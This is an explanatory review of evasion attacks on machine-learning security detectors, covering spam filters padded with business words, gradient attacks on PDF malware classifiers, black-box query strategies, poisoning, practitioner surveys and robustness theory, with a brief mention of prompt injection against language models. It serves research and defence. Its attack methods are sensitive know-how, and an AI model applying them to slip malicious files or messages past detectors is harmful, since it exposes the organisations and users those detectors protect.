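# Evasion attacks on machine-learning security models: why organisations lack good tools to prevent them

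## What an evasion attack on a security model is

Many organisations use security models, which are machine-learning models that pick out malicious files, messages, web pages and network connections from the far larger number of harmless ones. An evasion attack alters a malicious input so that a trained model classifies it as harmless, even though the file still does its damage or the message still carries its fraudulent link.

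Researchers have described such attacks since the early days of statistical spam filtering. Whether defenders lack an effective way to prevent them, as is often claimed, depends a good deal on what the attacker can see and change, and on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate. Both factors depend on how a detector normally works.

### From object to verdict

A security model works on numbers, called features, that software computes from a program or a message. For malware, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public data set of 3.2 million files in six formats, and software that describes a Windows program by 2,568 numbers. These record, among other things, the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it, the contents of its headers, details of its digital signature and whether certain text patterns appear. The software computes them without running the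 program. A model made up of many small decision trees then combines the numbers into a single score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Training sets the rules in the trees, using a large stock of files already labelled "malicious" or "harmless".

Detectors of this kind sit at several points in an organisation. On an endpoint (a laptop, phone or server), the detector examines files when they arrive or when someone opens them. At the mail gateway, it scores messages before delivery. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied a typical arrangement in which a single copy of the open-source filter SpamBayes serves the whole organisation and retrains on everyone's mail, perhaps once a week. SpamBayes uses two thresholds to classify messages as spam, legitimate or unsure. Other detectors analyse records of network connections.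 In *FENCE* (2019), Chernikova and Oprea experimented on one that detects traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers under a common controller) and another that detects malicious domain names.

Security products seldom rely on a machine-learning model alone. About 70 antivirus products feed VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files, and Joyce and colleagues note that these products use heuristics and signatures, which match known threats, as well as machine learning. Some mail filters likewise combine the model's score with other evidence. The rest of the product may therefore still catch an attack that gets past the model. This matters because much of the research attacks only the model.

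### A mail filter with three features

Suppose a mail filter adds 2 points for urgent wording and 3 points for a link to an unknown site, subtracts 0.5 points for each ordinary business word, and flags any message that scores 4 or more. A fraudulent message with urgent wording and an unknown link scores 5, so the filter flags it. If the sender adds three ordinary business words, the score falls to 5 − (3 × 0.5) = 3.5 and the message passes, even though the urgent wording and the link have not changed.

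The fraud depends on the urgency and the link, so the sender cannot easily remove them. But the filter also counts each business word as evidence that the email is legitimate, and adding those words takes no effort. Evidence that is so easy to add becomes weak once somebody has a reason to add it, however well it separated good mail from bad in the training data.

The obvious repairs either fail to stop the fraud or block honest mail. If the owner lowers the threshold to 3.5, the sender can add a fourth business word. If the owner removes the credit for business words, the filter will quarantine a genuine supplier who writes urgently about a late payment and links to a new payment page, because that message scores 5. A supplier's message with three business words has exactly the same features as the altered fraud, so no rule that uses only those features can pass one and stop the other. The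 filter would need another feature that differs between them and that the sender cannot easily change, such as whether the recipient has dealt with this sender before.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of spam filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter assigned weights to nearly 290,000 features and blocked a message if the weights of its features added up to more than a threshold. Lowd and Meek then worked out how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. A spammer with no feedback, who compared public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam, needed 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see whether they were blocked needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to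 be blocked, apparently because so much spam already contained random words. In the more accurate filter, adding the one feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining on recent mail made the attacks less effective.

### Neighbouring problems

Evasion is easy to confuse with other problems of security models that need different remedies. The closest is poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself by tampering with its training data. Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker who sends an organisation messages full of ordinary words, which the spam filter SpamBayes then learns to treat as signs of spam. Once these messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The attack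 was conspicuous, because at 2% of the messages, one version of it contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training mail combined.

Poisoning can also make evasion easier, and Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured both on malware. Against EMBER, an open classifier trained on data from 2018, they report evasion rates (the share of altered malicious files that get through) of 98.35% for a collection sorted by malware family and 92.20% for one sorted by type. These rates need careful interpretation because EMBER recognised only 42.1% of the first source collection and 73.4% of the second as malware before alteration. In a separate experiment, they added altered files with false labels to the training data. When these files made up only 0.5% of the family-sorted data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier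 rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

Model theft, or extraction, means copying a model by collecting its outputs for many inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classes it as a breach of confidentiality, whereas evasion corrupts the model's verdicts. Attackers often combine the two, since a copy lets them test evasion attempts in private.

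Malware authors hid their code long before defenders used machine learning. They compressed or encrypted a program to change its bytes, so that a signature for the known version no longer matched. That kind of concealment has to break one known pattern, whereas an evasion attack has to change a score that depends on hundreds or thousands of features. The distinction is not sharp, though, because compression also changes those features. An author trying only to avoid signatures may happen to evade a model, or may trigger a detection.

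Finally, concept drift can occur without an attacker targeting the model. Software changes and criminals write new programs, so a model trained on last year's files slowly goes out of date. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files. It still performed well on files from the following 12 weeks, but clearly worse on 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, although at least five products detected each file when it was scanned again a month or more later. Attackers may have tuned some of these files to evade detectors, while others may simply have been new. A missed file looks much the same in either case, so evasion attacks are hard to count from the outside.

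### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its features, internal weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and observe the outputs. A white-box attacker could look up the mail filter's half-point credit for business words, while a black-box attacker would have to discover it by sending test messages. The drop from 150 words to 30 in the study by Lowd and Meek gives some idea of how much such queries help.

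The difficulty of a black-box attack depends a good deal on what the system returns. If it returns a score, the attacker can see whether an alteration helped even when the verdict has not changed. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker has less information and must search for the point at which the verdict flips. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods, across machine learning in general, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In intermediate, grey-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for example which features it uses but not how it uses them.

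Košťál and Jureček note that outsiders rarely have access to the internals of a commercial antivirus product, so the black-box setting is more realistic. Researchers still use white-box attacks because they show how a model performs in the worst case, and because a defence that relies on a secret design may not work for long. An attacker without access to the internals can also build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the result transfers to the real target. Transfer is common but far from assured. Košťál and Jureček cite one attack generator for which 53.84% of files evaded EMBER, but only 11.41% evaded MalConv, a neural network for the same task.

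### The PDF experiment of 2013

The early spam research dealt with linear filters, which give every word a fixed weight, so the attacker only has to find the most useful words. Many security models are not linear, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack such models. They used the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's score changes with each feature and so shows the direction in which the score falls fastest. One group worked on images and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The other group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, worked on malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

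They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs and split them at random, five times over, into equal halves for training and testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the internal structure of a PDF. Taking an object out of such a file can corrupt it, while putting one in is fairly easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker to raise counts and never to lower them. If *x*⁰ is the original file's list of counts and *g* is the model's score, the attacker looks for the list *x* that makes *g*(*x*) as small as possible, subject to

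*x* ≥ *x*⁰ and *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*max,

where *d* is the total number of added keywords and *d*max the most that the attacker may add, up to 50. They set the detectors so that 0.5% of harmless files would raise an alarm.

An attacker with full knowledge of the linear detector almost always evaded it after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of model, and who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector, succeeded almost as often.

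Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because the search was poor. Their score is nearly flat far from the threshold, so the gradient-based search had no direction to follow and stopped where it began. The attack began to work once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones. Anyone testing a defence can easily mistake a poor search for robustness in the same way.

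The experiment was small, and the detector relied only on counts of keywords, which are about as easy to add as business words. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the altered counts corresponded to a real file, arguing that such a file would be easy to make. That is plausible for keyword counts in PDFs, but not for many other file types and features.

### Why an altered program is harder to make than an altered image

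Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general account of this difficulty. The problem space holds the real objects, such as programs, messages or images, and the feature space holds the lists of numbers that a model computes from them. A function φ maps an object *z* to its features, φ(*z*) = *x*. For images, the pixels are the input, so an attacker can change any of them independently within its range and still have an image, which need only look the same to a person. For programs, φ generally can't be reversed, because different programs can share the same features and some lists of numbers correspond to no program.

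In the botnet and domain detectors that Chernikova and Oprea studied, an attacker has to change related features together. If four features are shares of a whole, they must add up to 1, so raising one without lowering another produces an input that cannot exist. One extra network connection may also change a total, an average and a maximum at once. Chernikova and Oprea built an attack that makes these linked changes, and 12 additional connections were enough to change a verdict from malicious to harmless.

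According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a real attack on software has to meet four conditions. A tool must be able to make the changes automatically. The program must still work as before, which in practice means that it passes a set of tests, because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. It should look plausible to an analyst who opens it. The changes must also survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. Meeting these conditions alters features that the attacker did not intend to change, since a piece of borrowed code brings its own dependencies. If the attacker wants to move the program's features from *x* to *x* + δ, the result is *x* + δ + η, where the side effect η may raise or lower the model's score.

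Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if one exists in feature space within the allowed changes. The converse does not hold in general, but it does if the attacker can also produce every allowed change of features in a working object, as is roughly the case with images. A high success rate on feature vectors may therefore overstate what an attacker can do with real files, and results on images do not carry over to malware without further work. The four conditions make attacks harder but do not rule them out. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware that satisfies all four, and it produced an evasive application in a few minutes on average.

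### False positives and the operating point

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a model wrongly flags. A detector's operating point is the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and its owner usually chooses that threshold based on the false positive rate the organisation can tolerate. Because harmless files and messages vastly outnumber malicious ones, the rate must be very low. Joyce and colleagues write that many malware tasks require a rate below 0.1%.

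A detection rate means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. Košťál and Jureček report that the original 2018 EMBER model detected over 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% and over 92.99% at a rate of 0.1%. The stricter setting therefore nearly quadruples the share of missed malware, from about 1.8% to about 7%, even when no attacker has altered the files. The benchmark model of Joyce and colleagues detected 94.48% of malware in a newer and more varied set of files at a 1% false positive rate.

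The operating point also determines how much an attacker has to change an input to evade the model. If the owner of the three-feature mail filter raises the threshold from 4 to 4.5 to block fewer legitimate messages, the fraudulent message needs two business words instead of three to get through. Lowd and Meek saw the same effect on real mail. They ran their filters at a false positive rate of 10%, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable to added words.

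The same limit applies to defences. Biggio and colleagues suggested several ways to make their detectors harder to evade, such as drawing a tighter boundary around known harmless files, but added that any gain in security would probably bring more false positives. A claim that a defence halves the evasion rate is informative only if the false positive rate stayed the same, because a detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero. If the false positive rate rose beyond what the organisation can tolerate, the owner will have to raise the threshold again and lose some or all of the gain.

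## What organisations report in interviews and surveys

The belief that organisations lack good tools against attacks on their models comes largely from interviews by researchers at Microsoft. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that 25 of 28 organisations said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and of defences against them. The result's relevance to evasion depends on who answered, which attacks they had in mind and what they understood by a tool.

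### The Microsoft interviews

At each organisation, Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations, one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, none was a start-up, and most operated from the United States or Europe. The largest group was ten cybersecurity companies, but the questions covered all kinds of machine learning. One financial company, for example, worried about its product recommendation system. Kumar and colleagues did not separate answers about detectors from answers about other systems.

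The figure of 25 organisations without tools comes from the paper's introduction. The detailed findings give 22 of 25, because they leave out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction appears to count those three as lacking tools. The share is almost the same either way (88% or 89%). If the 25 organisations in the detailed findings had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 96%, so even its lower end would be a large majority.

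In the table behind the finding, three organisations answered yes and 22 answered no to the question "Do you secure your ML systems today". An organisation might answer no because no suitable tool exists, but also because it has never looked for one or has more urgent things to do.

Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation to pick from a list the attack that would affect it most. Poisoning received ten picks, model theft six, and adversarial examples, the entry closest to evasion, only two. (The picks across all attacks add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so there is a small error somewhere.) Poisoning may have been prominent because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. The best-known figure on missing tools therefore comes from respondents who were mostly more worried about other attacks than about evasion.

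Kumar and colleagues used "tools" to mean much more than software that makes a model harder to fool. They compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's set of routines for building secure software, and listed twelve things that ordinary software had and machine learning lacked. These included a shared catalogue of known attacks, secure coding rules, logs that a security team could search, a severity score for weaknesses, and a plan for responding to an attack. A detector that is harder to evade would fit, at most, under the last item on the list, the repair of a model after an attack. Software libraries for testing models against attacks already existed (they name three), but most organisations lacked an established practice like the one their security staff knew from other software.

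### Who took part in the later studies

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) looked for the reasons in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They interviewed 15 people, four of whom worked in cybersecurity, at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinational companies they approached declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Each participant described a current project, drew the steps from data to finished model, and marked where an attacker might strike. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how these would apply to the project.

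Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, focused on what keeps companies from adopting defences. They held 90-minute interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers who had at least a year of industry experience.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected 139 anonymous questionnaires, many by sending direct messages to members of online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Fifteen respondents worked in IT security. About a quarter may have been academics without industry experience, which Grosse and colleagues say could lower the number of attacks reported.

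None of these samples is representative, and all of them include more people who build models than people who defend networks. The samples are more useful for identifying causes than for estimating how common each cause is.

### Missing knowledge

Only five of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so at least 17 of the 22 that did not secure their systems lacked it. An organisation without that knowledge can report truthfully that it has no tools, but it is poorly placed to judge whether any exist. Many of the security analysts also assumed that the algorithms in popular machine-learning software were secure against manipulation, because large companies had released them.

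In the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents reported knowing about machine learning, but only 28.7% reported knowing about attacks on it. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners learned what their projects required, which was mainly to make the product work. Universities taught machine-learning security only in graduate computer science courses, so people from statistics or other fields had usually missed it.

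Many practitioners also confused attacks on a model with break-ins. One person interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues began to reason about evasion but ended up talking about access keys. A participant in the study by Mink and colleagues thought that an attack with adversarial examples "can only happen on the backend of our company". That is wrong for a security model, which classifies material from strangers. For example, anyone can send a message to a mail filter without breaking into the company's systems.

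The same confusion affects the survey results. In their questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues described evasion, without naming it, as "altering test data to harm model performance during deployment", and added a sentence about specially crafted inputs. Practitioners may take "test data" to mean files in the company's own storage. Eleven respondents dismissed the threat because outsiders could not reach the data, and one cited multi-factor login, access controls and encryption as protection. Those measures keep intruders away from stored data but do not stop a malicious file that arrives by the normal route.

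### Missing responsibility

Organisations that know about an attack may still expect someone else to deal with it. Ten of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews bought machine learning as a service, and one said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. In the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, four of 15 participants placed the responsibility elsewhere, for example with a client or "the other teams".

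Mink and colleagues trace part of this to how companies divide the work. One team gathers the data, another trains the model, a third runs it, and each knows little about what the others do. Security staff are even more separate, and one participant described them and the modellers as living in "two different sets of worlds". Defending a detector against evasion needs both groups, because the modellers know which features the score depends on and the security staff know which of those an attacker can easily change.

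Organisations tend to put other goals ahead of defence. Mink and colleagues report that organisations preferred to spend their developers' limited time on functionality and considered specialists in the field too expensive. Some participants would have given up a little performance for security, while others would have given up none. One who worked with a bank explained that accuracy meant money, so the security staff would have to adapt to the modellers. In the Microsoft interviews, all 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

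More recent evidence suggests that ownership remains unsettled, at least for AI in general. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* summarises a 2026 survey of more than 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. The chief information security officer or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and the same share said their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable.

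### Low perceived threat

Some organisations do nothing because they do not expect an attack. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main dangers were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Seven of the 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One of them, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model.

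In a larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, 49.6% of respondents rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Before describing any attack, Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents to name their most pressing security challenges in their own words. Three answers mentioned evasion, seven mentioned poisoning, and 35 concerned ordinary security such as access control. Respondents also rated poisoning as more relevant than evasion, but the questionnaire always presented poisoning first, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that people tired as they went on.

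Doubts about attackers' motives are often reasonable, since few people would profit from fooling a model that sorts podcasts. Such doubts are much less reasonable for a spam filter or malware detector, because the people it blocks have an obvious reason to evade it. The 15 respondents from IT security rated evasion as more relevant than other respondents did (p = 0.02), although the group is small and this was one of many comparisons. One cybersecurity participant, however, told Bieringer and colleagues that he could not yet imagine how evasion would work in practice. Another had seen many cases of criminals "doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", probably without knowing that the technique had a name.

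Some evidence also suggests that published research exaggerates the danger. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their models and data. Companies generally either let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs, or gave them no access. Black-box attacks in the literature often assumed more queries than these companies would allow. Grosse and colleagues still judged evasion relevant in practice, because some attacks need few queries. Their sample again covered AI of all kinds, and security models are often harder to close off than, say, an internal forecasting model. A company cannot stop outsiders from sending mail to its filter, and a criminal can often buy the same antivirus product as everyone else, so defenders can only choose how much feedback to give.

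### Missing technology

The interviews contain some signs that training and clearer job descriptions would not solve the problem, because ignorance, divided responsibility and low concern are not its only causes. Mink and colleagues list difficulty in finding applicable defences as a barrier, alongside organisational ones. Four respondents to the 139-person survey gave the difficulty of defending against evasion as a reason to consider it relevant. Another named the challenge of "achieving security guarantees while reducing false-positives", a conflict that every detector's owner faces when choosing an operating point.

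Because of that conflict, whether the technology is "missing" depends partly on how much accuracy an organisation will give up. A company that can tolerate losing one percentage point of accuracy can use a defence that a company unwilling to lose any would reject. Both might say in an interview that they have no suitable tool, but only the first would be mistaken.

Practitioners also wanted measurements, which a defence by itself does not supply. A machine-learning engineer told Kumar and colleagues that no system would be immune to spoofing, but "I need to know confidence levels and expected performance". Such measurements would help a company decide how far to rely on a model and what other safeguards to add. Mink and colleagues report that almost none of their participants assessed or monitored the threat. Participants judged models by accuracy and similar scores on ordinary data. When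 they tested with hostile inputs, they did so informally and by hand, in one case by promising colleagues a treat if they could break the model.

The interviews are much better evidence for the organisational causes than for the technical one. People can describe their own training, duties and priorities with some authority, but most of those interviewed had never tried a defence, so they were less able to judge the technical question of whether an adequate one exists.

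### Academic studies from 2026

Research with practitioners from 2026 gives little basis for saying the picture has changed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with security education (p = 0.017) and security work experience (p = 0.035), but not clearly with a background in machine learning. This fits the earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that people who know about attacks on models worry more about them. However, twelve people are far too few to show a trend, and part of the sample dates from before the recent spread of AI agents.

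Other researchers have turned to language models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with AI practitioners about red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is about the use of language models in security operations centres, where teams handle alarms. Both subjects matter to defenders, but neither paper is about evading malware or spam detectors.

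There was a small sign of change as early as 2022, when Grosse and colleagues could not confirm the finding from the Microsoft interviews that practitioners regarded attacks on models as futuristic. They noted that their survey came two to three years after those interviews, but the two samples differ so much that the contrast may have nothing to do with time.

### Industry surveys

Industry surveys are larger and more recent, but most of them concern a different problem, often whether security staff feel ready for attackers who use AI. *87% of Security Professionals See More AI Threats*, a 2026 article by Darktrace, reports that few of those professionals feel ready to stop such threats. Darktrace sells AI-based security products, so it benefits if readers find their present defences inadequate. A criminal who uses a language model to write a phishing message has not necessarily evaded anything.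 The message may get past a filter because it is well written, or the filter may stop it as it would any other.

The SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners and asked 57 senior security leaders a separate set of questions. Most organisations (78%) reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year. Reports of significant shortcomings of AI in threat detection and response are more relevant to evasion, and they rose from 45% of practitioners in 2025 to 63%. These shortcomings could include evasion, but also false alarms, poor integration or out-of-date models, and the published figure does not separate them. The rise may also reflect wider use, since people who rely on a tool more find more of its faults. Fourteen companies sponsored the survey, including Microsoft, Google, Fortinet and Arctic Wolf, and most of them sell security products. SANS itself trains security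 staff, so it has an interest in the report's advice to invest in training.

The technical publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) summarises the results. The most common concerns, at 49% each, were data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text mislead an AI system. As in evasion, the attacker controls the input, but the target is usually a language model doing a job other than security. About a quarter of respondents relied on AI for threat detection or incident response, so most would have had little chance to see a security model of their own fail. Only 7% reported no skills gap, but O'Reilly has a commercial interest in that finding because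 it sells courses.

Only 15% of respondents to a NetFoundry survey were very confident that their existing security tools could protect their AI deployments, according to Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026). This result is only superficially similar to Microsoft's, because the survey dealt with stolen credentials, exposed connections between programs, and AI agents that nobody monitors. NetFoundry sells secure networking, and its chief executive used the results to argue for an "identity-first approach" to these connections. The survey by Zeltser and Yu also asked how organisations secure the AI they deploy. Respondents relied most on general-purpose security tools and least on products made specifically for AI. Zeltser and Yu have a stake in the subject too, because they offer a framework and a product catalogue for choosing such protection.

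A sponsor's interest influences which questions a survey includes, though it does not make the figures false. Vendors learn more about their market by asking customers whether they feel prepared than by asking how often a product missed an altered file. Respondents were not asked whether they could prevent evasion attacks, so anyone who cites these surveys as evidence that companies cannot is going beyond the answers.

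### How far self-reports can be trusted

Surveys are most reliable on matters that respondents know directly. A manager knows whether the company has assigned staff to the problem, and an engineer knows whether anyone tested a model with hostile inputs before its release. The finding that only six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff is therefore more reliable than the finding that most lacked the right tools, though both come from the same interviews.

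How often attacks happen is much harder to establish this way. Grosse and colleagues asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four of the 139 respondents (17.3%) said yes. When asked to describe the worst case, six reported data breaches, four reported other ordinary attacks such as hijacked computing resources, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Only five described an attack on machine learning, and three of those were evasion. One involved job seekers who adapted their applications to a hiring system. The other two involved image recognition in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

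None of the three evasion cases involved a security model, but one respondent, in a remark about a different attack, described a fourth case that did. Users tried out various comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam models, then shared the results to help others get past them. This is a black-box evasion attack, and the respondent had evidently seen it happen, but the count of evasion cases does not include it.

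Unnoticed attacks cause a larger error in reported counts. Suppose that two companies each report ten evasions in a year. If the first notices one in 100, it has suffered 1,000, and if the second notices half, it has suffered 20. A company with better monitoring may even report more attacks than one that suffers more of them. A low count from practitioners who do not monitor for evasion is therefore only weak evidence that evasion is rare, though it is not evidence that evasion is common.

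Self-reports are just as unreliable on whether defences work. Nine of the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues believed they already used techniques that served as defences. Some of these, such as retraining a model or having a person check its output, may well make an attack harder, but the researchers did not test them. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven kinds of measure each organisation had adopted, giving written documentation the same weight as security testing. Respondents who knew about attacks on models reported more measures, 3.45 on average against 2.72, although the paper gives two different p-values for the gap, 0.0024 in the text and 0.05 in the appendix. The SANS survey has a similar limitation because it relies on practitioners' professional judgement. Nearly half of them named behavioural detection, which looks at what a program or user does, as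 their most effective control against AI-driven threats. Checking this would require running the same attacks against each control and comparing how many got through at the same false positive rate.

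## What theory says about robustness and the balance of costs

Interviews and surveys cannot settle whether an adequate defence against evasion is possible, but part of the question is mathematical. Since 2004 researchers have proved results about how easily an attacker can evade a model and how robust any model can be. Each proof depends on assumptions about the attacker, the model or the data. Some of the best-known proofs come from research on images, and their assumptions fit files, messages and network traffic less well.

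### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message. The spammer earns something from each spam message that gets through, but every change to a message has a cost, because it takes work or spoils the sales pitch. A rational spammer therefore alters a message only if it will earn more than the cost of the least costly change that gets it past the filter. On this view, the defender only has to make evasion unprofitable, even if it remains possible.

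Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when each change to a message either costs the spammer one unit or is impossible. But to calculate it, both sides would need to know the exact probability of every possible message. In more general cases the calculation is infeasible, because the number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a short game in which an ordinary filter goes first, the spammer responds at the lowest possible cost, and the filter adapts to that response.

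For each incoming message, the adapted filter works out which original spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into that message, and adds up their probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues tested it on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. When blocking a legitimate message was penalised ten times as heavily as missing a spam message, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. A spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message got all 481 spam messages past the ordinary filter. The adapted filter missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

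The recovery is impressive, but the defender moved last and knew the spammer's method, costs and budget exactly. The filter also relied on the spammer to disguise every message worth disguising. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this helped reduce false positives, because the filter could treat many undisguised messages as legitimate. But taken literally, their formula would also let spam through if the spammer went back to sending the original text.

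When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the game never settled. Words that made spam look legitimate became common in spam and lost that effect, so the spammer dropped them. The words then began to look legitimate again, and the spammer returned to them. Retraining was still worthwhile, because the adapted filter did better than an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels.

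### How many queries a cheap evasion takes

Spammers rarely know the filter as well as Dalvi and colleagues assumed. Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker can achieve using only queries to the filter in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any others. The goal is to find a message that passes and serves the attacker nearly as well as any other that passes. They call the task feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square of the number of features.

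For linear filters with numerical features, an attacker can provably get as close to the minimum cost of evasion as desired. If the attacker changes a blocked message into one that passes, one feature at a time, the verdict must flip at some point, which reveals a feature that affects the verdict. The attacker can then estimate the weights of the other features one by one.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder for an attacker to work with. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Lowd and Meek proved that, if all changes count equally, an attacker who doesn't fully understand the filter can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

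Lowd and Meek tried this on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail users' messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 for one filter, with a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000 for the other, with 23,000 dictionary words. The median result cost at most 17% more than the minimum. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attack could not start because no permitted change of words affected the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to prove, and note that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject would need far fewer queries.

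*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors whose harmless or malicious region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. An example is an anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal traffic and flags everything outside. Finding one small change that gets an attack past such a detector does not take exponentially many queries, although mapping the region's whole boundary can.

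Both proofs assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, and faces a detector that does not change during the search. Spammers come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since almost any set of words makes a message and anyone can open a test account. The assumptions fit programs and traffic less well, because many combinations of feature values don't correspond to anything that works. Many current malware detectors use decision trees or neural networks and are neither linear nor convex, so the theorems do not cover them, but they may still be vulnerable. Lowd and Meek also left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still help after the filter is retrained.

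Some rules defeat this kind of search. Lowd and Meek point out that if a filter passes only two particular messages and the attacker knows one of them, finding the other takes luck or an exponential number of tries. But such a filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail. A defender can also hinder the attacker by making the verdicts partly random. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a game-theoretic analysis in which the defender usually did best at one of two extremes, either randomising uniformly, without regard to accuracy, or not randomising at all.

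### Accuracy against robustness

A defender might accept that attackers will find the model's weaknesses and try to train a model with fewer of them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for some data, reducing these weaknesses must also reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof uses an artificial problem with two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the correct class, but their average indicates it more than 99% of the time. The attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, enough to reverse the weak ones but not the strong one.

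If the strong feature is correct with probability *p* and a classifier has an ordinary error rate of δ, then its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can get at most 76% right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack.

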